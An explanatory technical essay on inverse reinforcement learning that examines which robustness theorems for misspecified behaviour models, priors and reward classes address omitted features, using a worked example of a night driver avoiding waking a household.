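# Which robustness results for inverse reinforcement learning cover omitted features

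## Inverse reinforcement learning and three ways its assumptions can be wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the part of machine learning that infers an agent's values from its behaviour. A program, called the learner, receives a record of what the agent did and returns a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or action and represents what the agent values. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function that someone has already written and looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell formally stated the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, but the idea is older. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which applies IRL to real drivers' routes on a very large scale, credits the idea to Rudolf Kálmán, who worked on it in 1964 as inverse optimal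 control.

People want such a method for two different reasons. The first is that rewards are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some of what a driver trades off (following distance, pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane) and admit that they can drive well but could not state the weights. If the goal is only to copy the skill, the inferred reward can be wrong as long as the copied driving is good. The second reason is to find out what somebody wants, which requires the inferred reward itself to be right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write mainly with this second use in mind, as do Steinhardt and Evans in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum. They note that Stuart Russell and others have proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

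To infer values from behaviour, the learner needs assumptions about how values produce behaviour, which values are likely before it observes any behaviour, and which properties of a situation values can depend on. Any of these three assumptions can be wrong, and a proof that a method still works when one is wrong may not apply to the others.

### States, features and a driver at night

A state describes the agent's situation, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the roads around Pittsburgh this way, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 turns at intersections as actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Rewards add up over time, usually with a discount that multiplies a reward t steps from now by γ^t, for some γ between 0 and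 1. The value of a policy is the expected discounted total reward from following it.

Most IRL methods do not search through every conceivable reward function. They start from a list of features, which are measurable properties of a situation such as minutes of travel, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

Learning the reward then means learning k weights. The feature expectations of a policy π, written μ(π), are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy is expected to produce. Abbeel and Ng point out that the value of π is then w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are. A learner's reward class is the set of all reward functions it can represent. Weighted sums of k features form a much smaller class than tables with a separate number for every state.

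A driver going home late at night can take one of two routes. One takes 10 minutes and wakes nobody. The other takes 8 minutes but runs under a bedroom window and wakes one household. The driver's reward is −1 per minute and −4 per household woken, with no discounting. The long route has a total reward of −10 and the short one −12, so the driver has reason to take the long route.

### Three models of how a reward produces behaviour

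The reward alone does not determine how often the driver will take it. The learner also needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how the reward of the demonstrator (the agent whose behaviour the learner sees) turns into the demonstrator's policy. Skalse and Abate name three behaviour models that dominate the field. Two of them use Q\*(s, a), the expected discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

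In the optimal model, which is the simplest, the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q\*, so the driver takes the long route every time. If m is the weight on a minute and h is the weight on a household, the learner can deduce only that 10m ≥ 8m + h, or h ≤ 2m. If m = −1, then h is at most −2, but it could be −2,000. The inequality also holds for a driver who cares about nothing (m = h = 0).

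In the Boltzmann model better actions are exponentially more probable:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q\*(s, a)).

The parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the behaviour approaches the optimal model. With β = 1 the driver takes the long route with probability e^−10 / (e^−10 + e^−12), which is 0.88. How often the driver takes each route now gives information about how much better one route is, as well as which one is better, and this is much of the model's appeal.

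The maximum causal entropy model assumes the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for spreading out its choices. For a single choice between two routes, α = 1 again gives 0.88. The two formulas differ once routes branch. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The Boltzmann model compares actions at each junction, so it gives the separate path probability 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. A maximum entropy model over whole paths gives each of them 1/3. In effect, a turn becomes more probable when more good continuations follow it. If the driver's long route later splits into two equally good 10-minute variants, the Boltzmann probability of choosing it stays at 0.88, while the maximum causal entropy probability rises to 0.94.

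Even with the right behaviour model and unlimited data, behaviour rarely determines a single reward. If 100 were added to the reward for both routes, the driver would behave exactly as before. A reward is identifiable if unlimited behaviour data would determine it up to differences that do not matter, so identifiability depends heavily on which differences one is prepared to ignore. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) demonstrates the problem for the maximum entropy case. If a policy gives every action a nonzero probability, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability explains the policy perfectly. For the driver, this reward would be −0.13 for the long route and −2.13 for the short one, which has the correct gap of 2 but includes neither minutes nor households. A good fit to behaviour is therefore weak evidence that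 a learner has found the demonstrator's reasons.

### The three errors

A wrong behaviour model can be harmless. Suppose the learner assumes β = 1 but the driver is more reliable, with β = 2. The long route's share rises to 0.98, which the learner can explain exactly with a reward of −2 per minute and −8 per household. Every weight has doubled, so the ranking of routes is unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same observation in its own setting, where an expert whose reliability differs from the assumed level looks like an expert with a rescaled reward.

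Other mistakes about behaviour can make the learner infer the wrong reward. If the driver wrongly believes that the household is away on holiday, the short route looks like −8 against −10, and the driver takes it with probability 0.88. A learner that assumes the driver is fully informed, and has the correct weight of −1 on a minute, will infer a weight of 0 on a household. It makes this error even though both features are in its formula and the true reward is in its reward class, because it mistakes the driver's ignorance for indifference. Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar case, in which someone walks to a café that has already closed and a learner might infer that they like walking.

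They also worked through a numerical example in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. One learner assumes that she is optimal apart from random noise. After six days of watching her wait, it is very confident that the task matters less to her than the effort of doing it. A second learner allows for the possibility that Alice discounts the future hyperbolically, as procrastinators seem to, and it never becomes confident of this. Both learners consider the same candidate values and differ only in how they assume values lead to actions.

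The second kind of error is in the prior, the probabilities that a learner assigns to different rewards before observing any behaviour. A Bayesian learner multiplies the prior probability of each reward by the probability of the observed actions under that reward. If the prior gives nearly all its probability to rewards under which drivers do not care about noise, the learner's early estimates will be biased toward those rewards, though how quickly data correct this bias varies from case to case.

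But a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because updating only multiplies it. A learner that gives zero prior probability to every reward with a household term has in effect left households out. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compares a bad prior with a missing feature in simulations where a teacher shows a robot how to sort 50 objects into three bins. When the robot signalled its current guesses, the teacher could choose better examples, and the robot with the bad prior learned more. The robot that lacked one of the features used in the sorting rule could not learn the task from any examples, because it could not represent the correct rule.

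That is the third error, an omitted feature, which the true reward depends on but no reward in the learner's class can express. If a learner's only feature is minutes, it fits the night driver's record by choosing a single weight w so that 1 / (1 + e^−2w) equals 0.88. This gives w = +1, so the learner concludes that the driver likes extra minutes. The fit is perfect, and more nights at the same junction would only make the estimate more precise. The sign is wrong because extra minutes happen to come with a quiet street at this junction.

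The learned reward can misrank routes elsewhere. It gives +20 to a 20-minute route that wakes five households and +5 to a 5-minute route that wakes none, so it ranks the first route higher. The driver's own reward is −40 for the first and −5 for the second.

Keeping track of uncertainty does not help here. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) explains that a method that holds a probability distribution over rewards still only compares its hypotheses with each other and does not test whether any of them is correct. More varied behaviour can help reveal the problem. Suppose the driver also meets a quiet pair of routes, again 10 and 8 minutes, with nobody woken on either. The long route is now merely slower, and the driver takes it with probability 0.12. The minutes-only learner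 needs w = −1 to fit the quiet pair and w = +1 to fit the household pair. With equal data from both, its best compromise is w = 0, which predicts an even split at each junction and is badly wrong at both.

| Choice | Route | True reward | Driver takes it | Score at +1 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household pair | 10 min, nobody woken | −10 | 0.88 | +10 |
| | 8 min, one household woken | −12 | 0.12 | +8 |
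| Quiet pair | 10 min, nobody woken | −10 | 0.12 | +10 |
| | 8 min, nobody woken | −8 | 0.88 | +8 |
| New choice | 20 min, five households woken | −40 | almost never | +20 |
| | 5 min, nobody woken | −5 | almost always | +5 |

Bobu and colleagues describe the same pattern in robots. A person may want something outside the robot's hypotheses, but the robot can still explain the input so far fairly well and treats the mismatch as slight human noise. Each new input may fit some hypothesis, but eventually no single hypothesis fits them all. How soon that happens depends on what the demonstrator encounters, and a driver who never encounters the quiet pair will never reveal that a feature is missing.

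Real applications can omit relevant features too, much like the minutes-only learner. Ziebart and colleagues suppose that taxi drivers trade off factors such as time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance costs, but the features in their model are 22 counts of road types, speeds, lanes and turns. The model predicts well. Its most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model based on travel time alone. But it has no feature for stress, so if drivers avoid some kind of road because it is stressful, the weight on that kind of road has to account for the stress too, which works as long as that kind of road and stress occur together.

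### Where does the theorem place the true reward?

Whether a robustness theorem for IRL covers omitted features depends mostly on where it assumes the true reward lies. If it assumes the true reward is in the learner's reward class, it rules out omitted features, however much error it tolerates elsewhere. This assumption is usually called realizability. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general form from reinforcement learning theory, that the true model or value function belongs to the chosen class, and calls it universally adopted in the line of work it discusses.

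A paper about misspecification may still assume that the true reward belongs to a known class. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) makes this assumption, so the misspecification it studies must be somewhere other than in the reward. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) separates two assumptions that are easy to confuse. Under its "Reward Class Assumption", the true reward belongs to a known class. Under its "Demonstrator Class Assumption", the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class and the reward can be anything. A guarantee based on the second assumption does not depend on a list of reward features, but it does require that the learner can represent the driver's pattern of choices.

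Some results allow part of the true reward to fall outside the class. The residual is the part that the best reward in the class does not reproduce, and a theorem whose statement includes a residual is at least about omission.

Skalse and Abate take the reward class to be every function of the given states and actions, and they assume that the true reward is in it. A feature can still be omitted if the given states leave it out, even though there is no separate list of features that could be incomplete.

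### Missing from the formula, or missing from the state

The minutes-only learner could leave out households in two ways. Its records may show which streets have bedroom windows while its reward formula has no term for them, or the records may not include the windows.

The learner's reward formula can be too simple even when every relevant variable is recorded, and a richer formula then fixes the problem. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) tests a case in which the true reward contains products of two state variables, but the learner's formula allows only the square of each. Similarly, a learner that adds up separate terms for "noise" and "night" cannot represent a driver who minds noise only at night. The same paper notes that the problem goes away in discrete environments if each case has its own feature, because the learner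 can then fit a separate number to each case it can distinguish.

The Google Maps work tried something similar on a global scale. Its features for a stretch of road include predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit, name changes and road type, but it is also meant to capture preferences about safety and scenery. It compared a linear formula and a neural network with a third option, a separate reward parameter for each of 360 million road segments. In nine test cities, the linear formula reproduced a driver's exact route 45.5% of the time, and the separate parameters did so 49.3% of the time. In Nottingham, the map had wrongly marked a usable road as private property because of a gate that nobody ever closes. The separate parameters overrode this error by putting a large positive reward on the segment, although the learner had no feature for the gate always being open.

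A learner that fits a separate number for each segment could also account for the sleeping household, provided the house stays where it is and drivers have shown that they avoid it. The learner could not generalize this avoidance to a street that drivers have seldom had the chance to use or avoid. It also could not handle a household that was asleep at 3 a.m. and out at 3 p.m., because it assigns the segment the same number at both hours.

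When the state description itself omits a relevant feature, no reward function over those states can make up for the omission. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Treatment A is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and Treatment B is best for everyone else. Doctors always prescribe accordingly, but the dataset leaves out blood pressure. Because patients who look identical in the data receive different treatments, ordinary IRL may infer that B has the higher reward and that doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 would assign B an advantage of about 1.1 (the logarithm of 3) for every patient, including those for whom A is better. Benac and colleagues observe that the choice between blaming the doctors and suspecting a missing variable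 depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors more.

The same thing can happen with the driver, and then the quiet pair no longer helps. Suppose the household is at home on half of all nights, and the log records only "10 minutes or 8 minutes". The household pair and the quiet pair become the same state. The driver takes the long route 88% of the time on half the nights and 12% of the time on the other half, or 50% overall. A learner with w = 0 predicts 50%. When the gap was in the formula, the learner's prediction failed at two junctions that it could tell apart. Here it fits perfectly again, and w = 0 implies that the driver does not care how long the journey takes.

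### Features that the demonstrator ignores

In all of these cases, the driver cares about the household, so it affects the choice of route and leaves a trace in behaviour even where the learner cannot interpret the trace. A driver with a reward of −1 per minute and no term for households would take the 8-minute route with probability 0.88 in both the household pair and the quiet pair. The minutes-only learner would then correctly learn w = −1, with realizability satisfied and zero residual on both pairs. Because this reward ignores households, a car using it would drive past five bedroom windows to save a minute.

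If waking people is wrong, there is a problem here, but it would not count as an error under an IRL theorem, because the "true reward" in these theorems is the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng suggest in a footnote that for a driver it may be "personal happiness". Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the aim as capturing the true intentions of the observed agent as faithfully as possible. If the driver doesn't care about waking people, a faithful reward won't penalize it. Adding a household feature would not change this, because its correct weight would be 0. The missing information would have to come from another source, such as the people in the house.

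A morally relevant feature can be absent from a learned reward because the demonstrator acted on it but the learner could not express it, or because the demonstrator never acted on it. Only the first is the kind of omitted feature that theorems about IRL can address. The two can also occur together. Suppose the right weight on a woken household is −4 and the driver's own weight is −1. The driver takes the long route with probability 0.27, and the minutes-only learner learns a weight of −0.5 per minute. If the learner is given the missing feature and some trips from the quiet pair, it will recover the driver's weights of −1 per minute and −1 per household, but it cannot recover the other −3 per household because the driver's behaviour does not reflect it.

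## Skalse and Abate's conditions for tolerating a wrong behaviour model

A wrong β leaves the night driver's preferences intact in the learned reward, but a mistake about what the driver believes can distort them. Skalse and Abate (2023) give a general test for telling harmless errors in the behaviour model from harmful ones. For the Boltzmann and optimal models, they list exactly which errors a learner can tolerate and prove that no guarantee covers any others.

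They describe learning with two functions. The function g is how demonstrators really turn a reward into a policy, so if the true reward is R\*, the learner sees the policy g(R\*). The function f is the behaviour model that the learner assumes. With unlimited data, the learner ends up with some reward R_H for which

f(R_H) = g(R\*).

The learner assumes that the demonstrator's policy comes from its reward through a behaviour model f, while the policy actually comes from the true reward R\* through g. If f and g differ, the model is misspecified. The learner infers a reward R_H that would produce the observed policy if f were correct, so f(R_H) = g(R\*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if, for every possible R\*, every R_H that solves this equation is equivalent to R\*. Because the learner sees exact probabilities, any remaining error is not due to limited data. The details of the algorithm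 don't matter either, as long as it relies on f.

The definition has two more conditions. First, a learner that assumes f must infer a reward equivalent to the true one when f is the correct model. Without this condition, f could count as robust to g even if f produces the same policy for two non-equivalent rewards, as long as g never produces that policy. Second, f must be able to produce every policy that g can. Skalse and Abate write this as Im(g) ⊆ Im(f), where Im(f), the image of f, is the set of all policies that f can produce. If this condition fails, the data may contain behaviour that no reward explains under f, and the result then depends on the learning algorithm.

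### When two rewards are equivalent

Skalse and Abate use two definitions of "equivalent" rewards. The weaker one requires two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

A third option for the driver, a 13-minute detour that wakes nobody, shows the difference. The true rewards are −10 for the long route, −12 for the short route and −13 for the detour. If a learner infers that the weight on a household is −10 instead of −4, the short route's reward falls to −18. The long route is still best, so the optimal policy has not changed, but the short route now ranks below the detour.

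The order also includes policies that mix routes. A driver who flips a coin between the long route and the detour gets −11.5 on average, which beats the short route's −12. If the weight on a household were −2.5, the short route would score −10.5 and beat the coin flip, although the three routes on their own would still rank long, short, detour. Ordering all policies alike is therefore a demanding standard, because two rewards meet it only if the gaps between the routes' scores are in the same proportion.

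For a single choice like this one, the only changes that keep the whole order are adding the same number to every route and multiplying every reward by a positive number. Longer journeys allow more. One such change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It gives the agent a bonus for arriving in a state and takes the bonus back when the agent leaves. If Φ(s) is the bonus for state s, and s′ is the state that an action leads to, the new reward is

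R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The bonuses cancel over a whole journey, except for the one at the starting point, which is the same for every policy. This happens only if the γ in the formula is the agent's discount rate.

Another change, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action without changing the action's expected reward. If the short route wakes the household on half of all nights, a reward of −8 on quiet nights and −16 on the others has the same effect on behaviour as −12 every night. An outcome that never happens can have any reward. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other.

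### What each model tolerates

Their main tool is Lemma 2.2. If f leads to an equivalent reward when it is correct, then f is robust to g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some rule t that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the demonstrator must behave just as the learner's model predicts for a different but equivalent reward. The driver with β = 2 passes this test because that driver behaves like a β = 1 driver with doubled weights.

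If g = f∘t, any R_H that the learner finds satisfies f(R_H) = f(t(R\*)). Since the learner recovers an equivalent reward when f is correct, R_H is equivalent to t(R\*), which is equivalent to R\*. For the converse, the condition on images means that for each R, f maps some reward to the policy g(R). Let t(R) be such a reward. If f is robust to g, then t(R) must be equivalent to R.

With this lemma, one can find what a model tolerates by listing the changes to a reward that preserve equivalence and applying the model after each one. Theorems 3.1 to 3.4 do this for the three standard models.

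| Model the learner assumes | Tolerable errors if only the optimal policies matter | Tolerable errors if the whole order matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any behaviour that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong α |

The Boltzmann model tolerates a lot of misspecification if only the optimal policies matter. Suppose a driver takes the long route on 60% of nights, the detour on 39% and the short route on 1%. With the true rewards, no value of β produces these frequencies. But the driver takes the long route most often, so a Boltzmann learner correctly concludes that it is the best. The learner would reach the wrong conclusion from the driver who thinks the household is on holiday, because this driver mostly takes the short route although the long one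 is better.

The rest of the reward can still be badly wrong. With β = 1, the learner explains the 60–39–1 split by placing the detour 0.43 below the long route and the short route 4.1 below it, when the true distances are 3 and 2. The learner would conclude that waking a household is as bad as 30 minutes of driving, when for this driver it is as bad as four minutes. That error is acceptable if the goal is a car that takes the driver's favourite route home, but not if the goal is to learn what the driver values. For the second goal, the relevant result is Theorem 3.2, which allows only errors in β, although β may differ from one reward to another, as it would if drivers took more care when more was at stake.

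The optimal model tolerates no error about how the agent behaves, because two rewards produce the same behaviour under it exactly when they have the same optimal policies. Any change in behaviour therefore implies a change in the optimal policies. Skalse and Abate consider only which actions an optimal agent takes, not how often it takes each one. If the driver takes the short route on one night in a thousand, the learner has to conclude that both routes are optimal, and therefore that waking a household is exactly as bad as two minutes of driving. A Boltzmann policy, by contrast, also depends on the overall scale of the reward. An error in β affects only that scale, so it doesn't change the order of policies.

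Even two popular behaviour models can fail to be robust to each other. Suppose one quiet route takes 8 minutes and another takes 8.5, but the slower one later splits into two equally good variants. A demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model with α = 1 values the choice of variants at 0.69 minutes (the natural logarithm of 2) and takes the slower route 55% of the time. A Boltzmann learner would conclude that the slower route is better.

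In the later paper that combines and extends their results, Skalse and Abate argue that a tolerance for errors of scale is natural for behaviour models in general. If a model is continuous, so that small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy, the policy must depend at least partly on the reward's scale. Otherwise, shrinking any reward towards zero would leave the policy unchanged, and by continuity that policy would be the one for a reward of zero, so every reward would produce the same behaviour. They also add an exception to the 2023 result on the optimal model. That model does not generally determine the whole order of policies, but it does with one state and two actions, where knowing the better action is enough. The night driver's original choice between two routes is such a case, though even there the model tolerates no error.

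### Measuring how wrong a reward is

An equivalence test does not distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a completely wrong one. Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore replaced equivalence with a distance in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Under their Definition 1, f is ε-robust to g if every reward the learner can end up with is within ε of the true one. The other conditions stay the same, except that "within ε" replaces "equivalent".

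The distance they use for most of their concrete results is a STARC distance (short for Standardised Reward Comparison). The plain distance between two lists of rewards would not work, since a reward and its double can be far apart while ordering all policies alike. The STARC distance removes such differences in three steps:

1. Among all the rewards that one can reach from R by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, take the smallest.
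2. Divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. If only one of them ranks all policies equally, the distance is 0.5. When neither does, Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning roughly unrelated. By their formula, though, orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is still a large error.

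The reason for choosing this distance is its link to regret, the value that someone loses by optimizing the wrong reward. Let J₁(π) be the value of policy π under the true reward R₁. If a learned reward R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

for some constant U that does not depend on the rewards. A small distance therefore limits how much anyone can lose by following R₂. There is a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some switch which R₂ approves of would be costly under R₁.

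Theorem 1 is the counterpart of Lemma 2.2. For the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, f is ε-robust to g exactly when g is equivalent to transforming the reward and then applying f, where the transformation moves each reward by at most ε. Skalse and Abate show that these transformations consist of any number of changes that preserve the order of policies, plus one further shift of limited size. For small ε, the sensitivity paper limits this shift to about ε times the length of the standardized reward. Skalse and Abate's combined paper corrects the limit to about 2ε times that length, because the distance includes a factor of one half.

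Skalse and Abate admit that this condition is hard to interpret, so they look at particular errors. A natural first case is a small error in the policy itself. This can arise when the demonstrator's behaviour is always close to what the model predicts, or when the learner has estimated the probabilities from a limited number of nights. Theorem 2's condition for such an error to be safe is that rewards far apart must always lead to policies far apart. Theorem 3 shows that no continuous behaviour model meets this condition for any ε below 1.

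The problem arises when people have weak preferences. A driver with weights of −0.001 per minute and −0.004 per household takes the long route with probability 0.5005, and a driver with the opposite weights takes it with probability 0.4995. Their values are opposites, at distance 1, but an error of 0.001 in the observed probability is enough to make one driver look like the other.

Skalse and Abate say that this example is not very worrying by itself, because rewards so close to zero are unlikely. Requiring all rewards to have some minimum size is not enough to avoid the problem, because Theorem 3 still applies if the class contains every reward of a given size. For example, if 100 is added to the reward for both of the indifferent driver's routes, the reward is no longer small, but the driver still hardly cares which route to take. An assumption that rules this out has to concern the part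 of the reward that affects choices. For people with clear preferences, then, Theorem 3 is a weaker objection to IRL than it first appears.

### A small error in the discount rate

Theorems 4 and 5, which concern the discount rate γ and the dynamics (the probabilities that each action leads to each state), are harder to dismiss. If the learner has either of them even slightly wrong, none of the three standard models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. For the discount rate, the only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next. The 2023 paper had already shown that a learner with such errors isn't guaranteed to get exactly the right optimal policies, but it left open whether a small error in γ would cause only a small error in the reward. Theorem 4 shows that this is not guaranteed.

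The sensitivity paper explains this with a three-state environment, which can be adapted to the driver's choice of route. In the adapted version, the long route has two legs of 5 minutes each. Each leg takes one time step, as does the whole short route, and the driver discounts at γ = 0.98 per step. The long route is worth −5 − 0.98 × 5 = −9.9 and the short one −12, so the driver takes the long route with probability 0.89.

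Suppose a second driver gets +975 from the first leg and −1,005 from the second. The long route is worth 975 − 0.98 × 1,005 = −9.9 to this driver, the same as to the first. The two drivers behave identically because their rewards differ only by potential shaping, with a bonus of 1,000 at the point between the two legs.

Suppose the learner assumes that γ is 0.99 and also uses 0.99 to plan. The long route is then worth −9.95 under the first driver's reward and −19.95 under the second driver's, while the short route is worth −12 under both. So the long route is now better under the first reward, and the short route is better under the second. But the learner has seen the same policy from both drivers, so whatever reward it returns will be wrong for at least one of them. A more accurate γ does not solve the problem, because if the error were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, a bonus 100 times as large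 would have the same effect.

This also explains the figure of 0.5. With large enough bonuses, two rewards that produce the same behaviour at one discount rate can be almost completely opposed at another, with a distance close to 1. A single learned reward therefore cannot be closer than about 0.5 to both.

An error in the dynamics works in a similar way, through S′-redistribution. Suppose the short route wakes the household on 50% of nights, and the driver's reward is −8 if everyone sleeps on and −16 if they wake, or −12 on average. Another driver, with a reward of −212 if they sleep on and +188 if they wake, also averages −12 and behaves identically. If the learner believes the chance of waking them is 51%, the short route is worth −12.08 under the first reward and −8 under the second. Under the second reward, the short route is now better than the long one.

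Skalse and Abate call their results a serious challenge to using IRL to find out what people want. A natural objection is that nobody has the second driver's values in either example. The definition requires a guarantee for every conceivable reward, so the guarantee fails if there is even one counterexample, however absurd.

In their combined paper, Skalse and Abate consider how much the results depend on such cases. It can help to assume both that the true reward is ordinary and that the learner prefers ordinary rewards, which means restricting the true and learned rewards to the same smaller class. The first assumption alone is not enough, because every ordinary reward has absurd counterparts that produce the same behaviour, and the learner might return one of those. The second alone doesn't help much, since the true reward might be absurd.

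This can work well with the driver's two features. If the learner considers only rewards with a fixed weight per minute and a fixed weight per household, it cannot infer a reward of +975 for one 5-minute leg and −1,005 for the next. If this learner also sees the quiet pair, with the long route again split into two legs, and assumes γ = 0.99 when the truth is 0.98, it infers weights of −0.97 per minute and −4 per household. The true weights are −1 and −4, so the small error in γ causes only a small error in the reward.

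This protection works only if the class contains the true reward. In the sensitivity paper, Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the class as a way around Theorems 4 and 5, but they warn that this is not straightforward, partly because one must ensure that this condition holds. If it does not, the learner has an omitted feature. Restricting the class to make IRL less sensitive to a wrong discount rate can therefore introduce the third kind of error.

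### Both rewards must be in the class

Skalse and Abate's 2023 framework allows restricted classes of reward functions. They mention rewards that are linear in some features as a common example, and show that their results carry over to any class. By Theorem 4.1, if f is robust to g when all rewards are possible, it stays robust when only some are, unless f and g no longer differ on the smaller class. A partial converse also holds. They conclude that restricting the class does not change the problem significantly. They also use restricted classes to address known priors, by taking the class to be a set of likely rewards.

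Theorem 4.1 does not cover omitted features, even though a learner with few features has a small class of rewards. In the restricted definition, both R₁ and R₂ in the condition "if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ is equivalent to R₂" come from the smaller class, with one standing for the learned reward and the other for the true one. The theorem holds because a smaller class leaves fewer pairs of rewards to check. When a feature is missing, the learned reward is inside the class and the true one is outside, so the condition does not apply to that pair.

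The sensitivity paper states the assumption openly. One reason it gives for restricting the class of reward functions is prior knowledge, such as knowing that the reward cannot depend on certain features of the environment. This reason is sound when the knowledge is correct, but a designer who leaves out households because nobody thought of them ends up with the same restricted class without that knowledge.

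The driver's reward is not in the minutes-only learner's class, so the premise fails and the theorems give no guarantee. If the learner sees only the household pair, it still fits perfectly at w = +1.

This answer is perfect by the framework's measure. It gives the two routes +10 and +8, while their true rewards are −10 and −12. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the two rewards rank all policies at this junction the same way and the STARC distance between them is 0. The framework compares rewards only within the environment where the learner was trained, and the learner's mistake about minutes has no consequences there.

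No single w fits the driver's behaviour at both junctions in the quiet pair, which reveals the mistake. The premise and the condition Im(g) ⊆ Im(f) therefore both fail, and the framework does not determine what the learner returns.

We can still measure each candidate's distance from the true reward across the two junctions. Any positive w ranks the routes correctly at the household junction and wrongly at the quiet one, and any negative w does the reverse. The distance is 0.71 in both cases and 0.5 for w = 0. The closest reward in the class is therefore w = 0, which is indifferent to everything, and even its distance equals the threshold in Theorems 4 and 5. Improving the behaviour model would not change these distances, because they depend only on the rewards.

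The framework can express the omission as an error in the behaviour model, but the learner does not tolerate that error. The "true reward" is then the driver's −1 per minute, which is in the class, and g describes someone who has this reward but avoids waking people for reasons the learner does not model. At the household junction, g produces the long route with probability 0.88, so the learner infers w = +1. The distance between +1 and −1 is 1, the maximum.

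The answer would be different if every driver minded waking a household less than driving for two more minutes. Every driver who dislikes driving would then still prefer the short route, and the learner would get the sign of w right. But the guarantee would cover only the driver's attitude to minutes, and somebody worried about omitted features wants to know about the driver's attitude to waking households.

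### A separate number for every move

A learner could avoid the problem of choosing features by assigning a separate reward to every possible move from one state to another. Skalse and Abate state their main theorems for this unrestricted class of rewards. With both pairs of routes in the environment, such a learner can give the long route an advantage of 2 at the household junction and a disadvantage of 2 at the quiet one. This orders policies exactly as the true reward does. The learner needs no feature for households, and by Theorem 3.2 it would still get the order right if its β were wrong.

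But this guarantee may not hold in an environment that differs from the one in which the learner saw the driver. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate show that it still holds if only the starting points of journeys change, so it would not matter if the driver began to meet the quiet junction more often. It does not hold if the dynamics or the discount rate change, even if the behaviour model is exactly right.

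Suppose roadworks divert the long route, so that the turn that used to lead to a quiet road now leads under the bedroom window. The learner's table has an entry for taking that turn and arriving under the window. That never happened during training, so the entry could be −500 or +500 without affecting the fit. Skalse and Abate's combined paper shows that, whatever policy the learner observed, two rewards can explain it equally well in the old environment and still be at the maximum distance of 1 from each other in the new one.

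A learner with a weight on households would cope with the diversion, because it could apply the same weight to the new road. Features let a learned reward carry over to new places, which a table can't do, although a table omits nothing in the old places.

The table also cannot represent a distinction that the states leave out. If the log does not record whether the household is at home, the driver's reward is not a function of the recorded states and actions, so it lies outside even the unrestricted class. The driver's behaviour does not fit the framework either, because g must return one policy over the recorded states, and the driver follows two, depending on whether the household is at home.

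Skalse and Abate leave several extensions for later work, including environments that the agent can only partly observe. In the driver's case, however, the learner has the partial view, and the driver knows whether anyone is at home. In their review of related work, they cite a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that optimizing a reward that depends on only some of the relevant features can, under certain assumptions, lead to arbitrarily bad policies. That result concerns a reward that already lacks the features, and does not address what an IRL learner would infer without them.

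## Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's bound on the error from a wrong human model

Skalse and Abate look for guarantees that hold for every conceivable reward, and mostly find none. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask a milder question, which is whether the inferred reward gets closer to the truth as the learner's model of human behaviour does. They point out that nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, so reward learning would look ill-fated if small errors in the model could ruin the inference. They find that small errors can ruin it in principle, but not under assumptions they consider reasonable.

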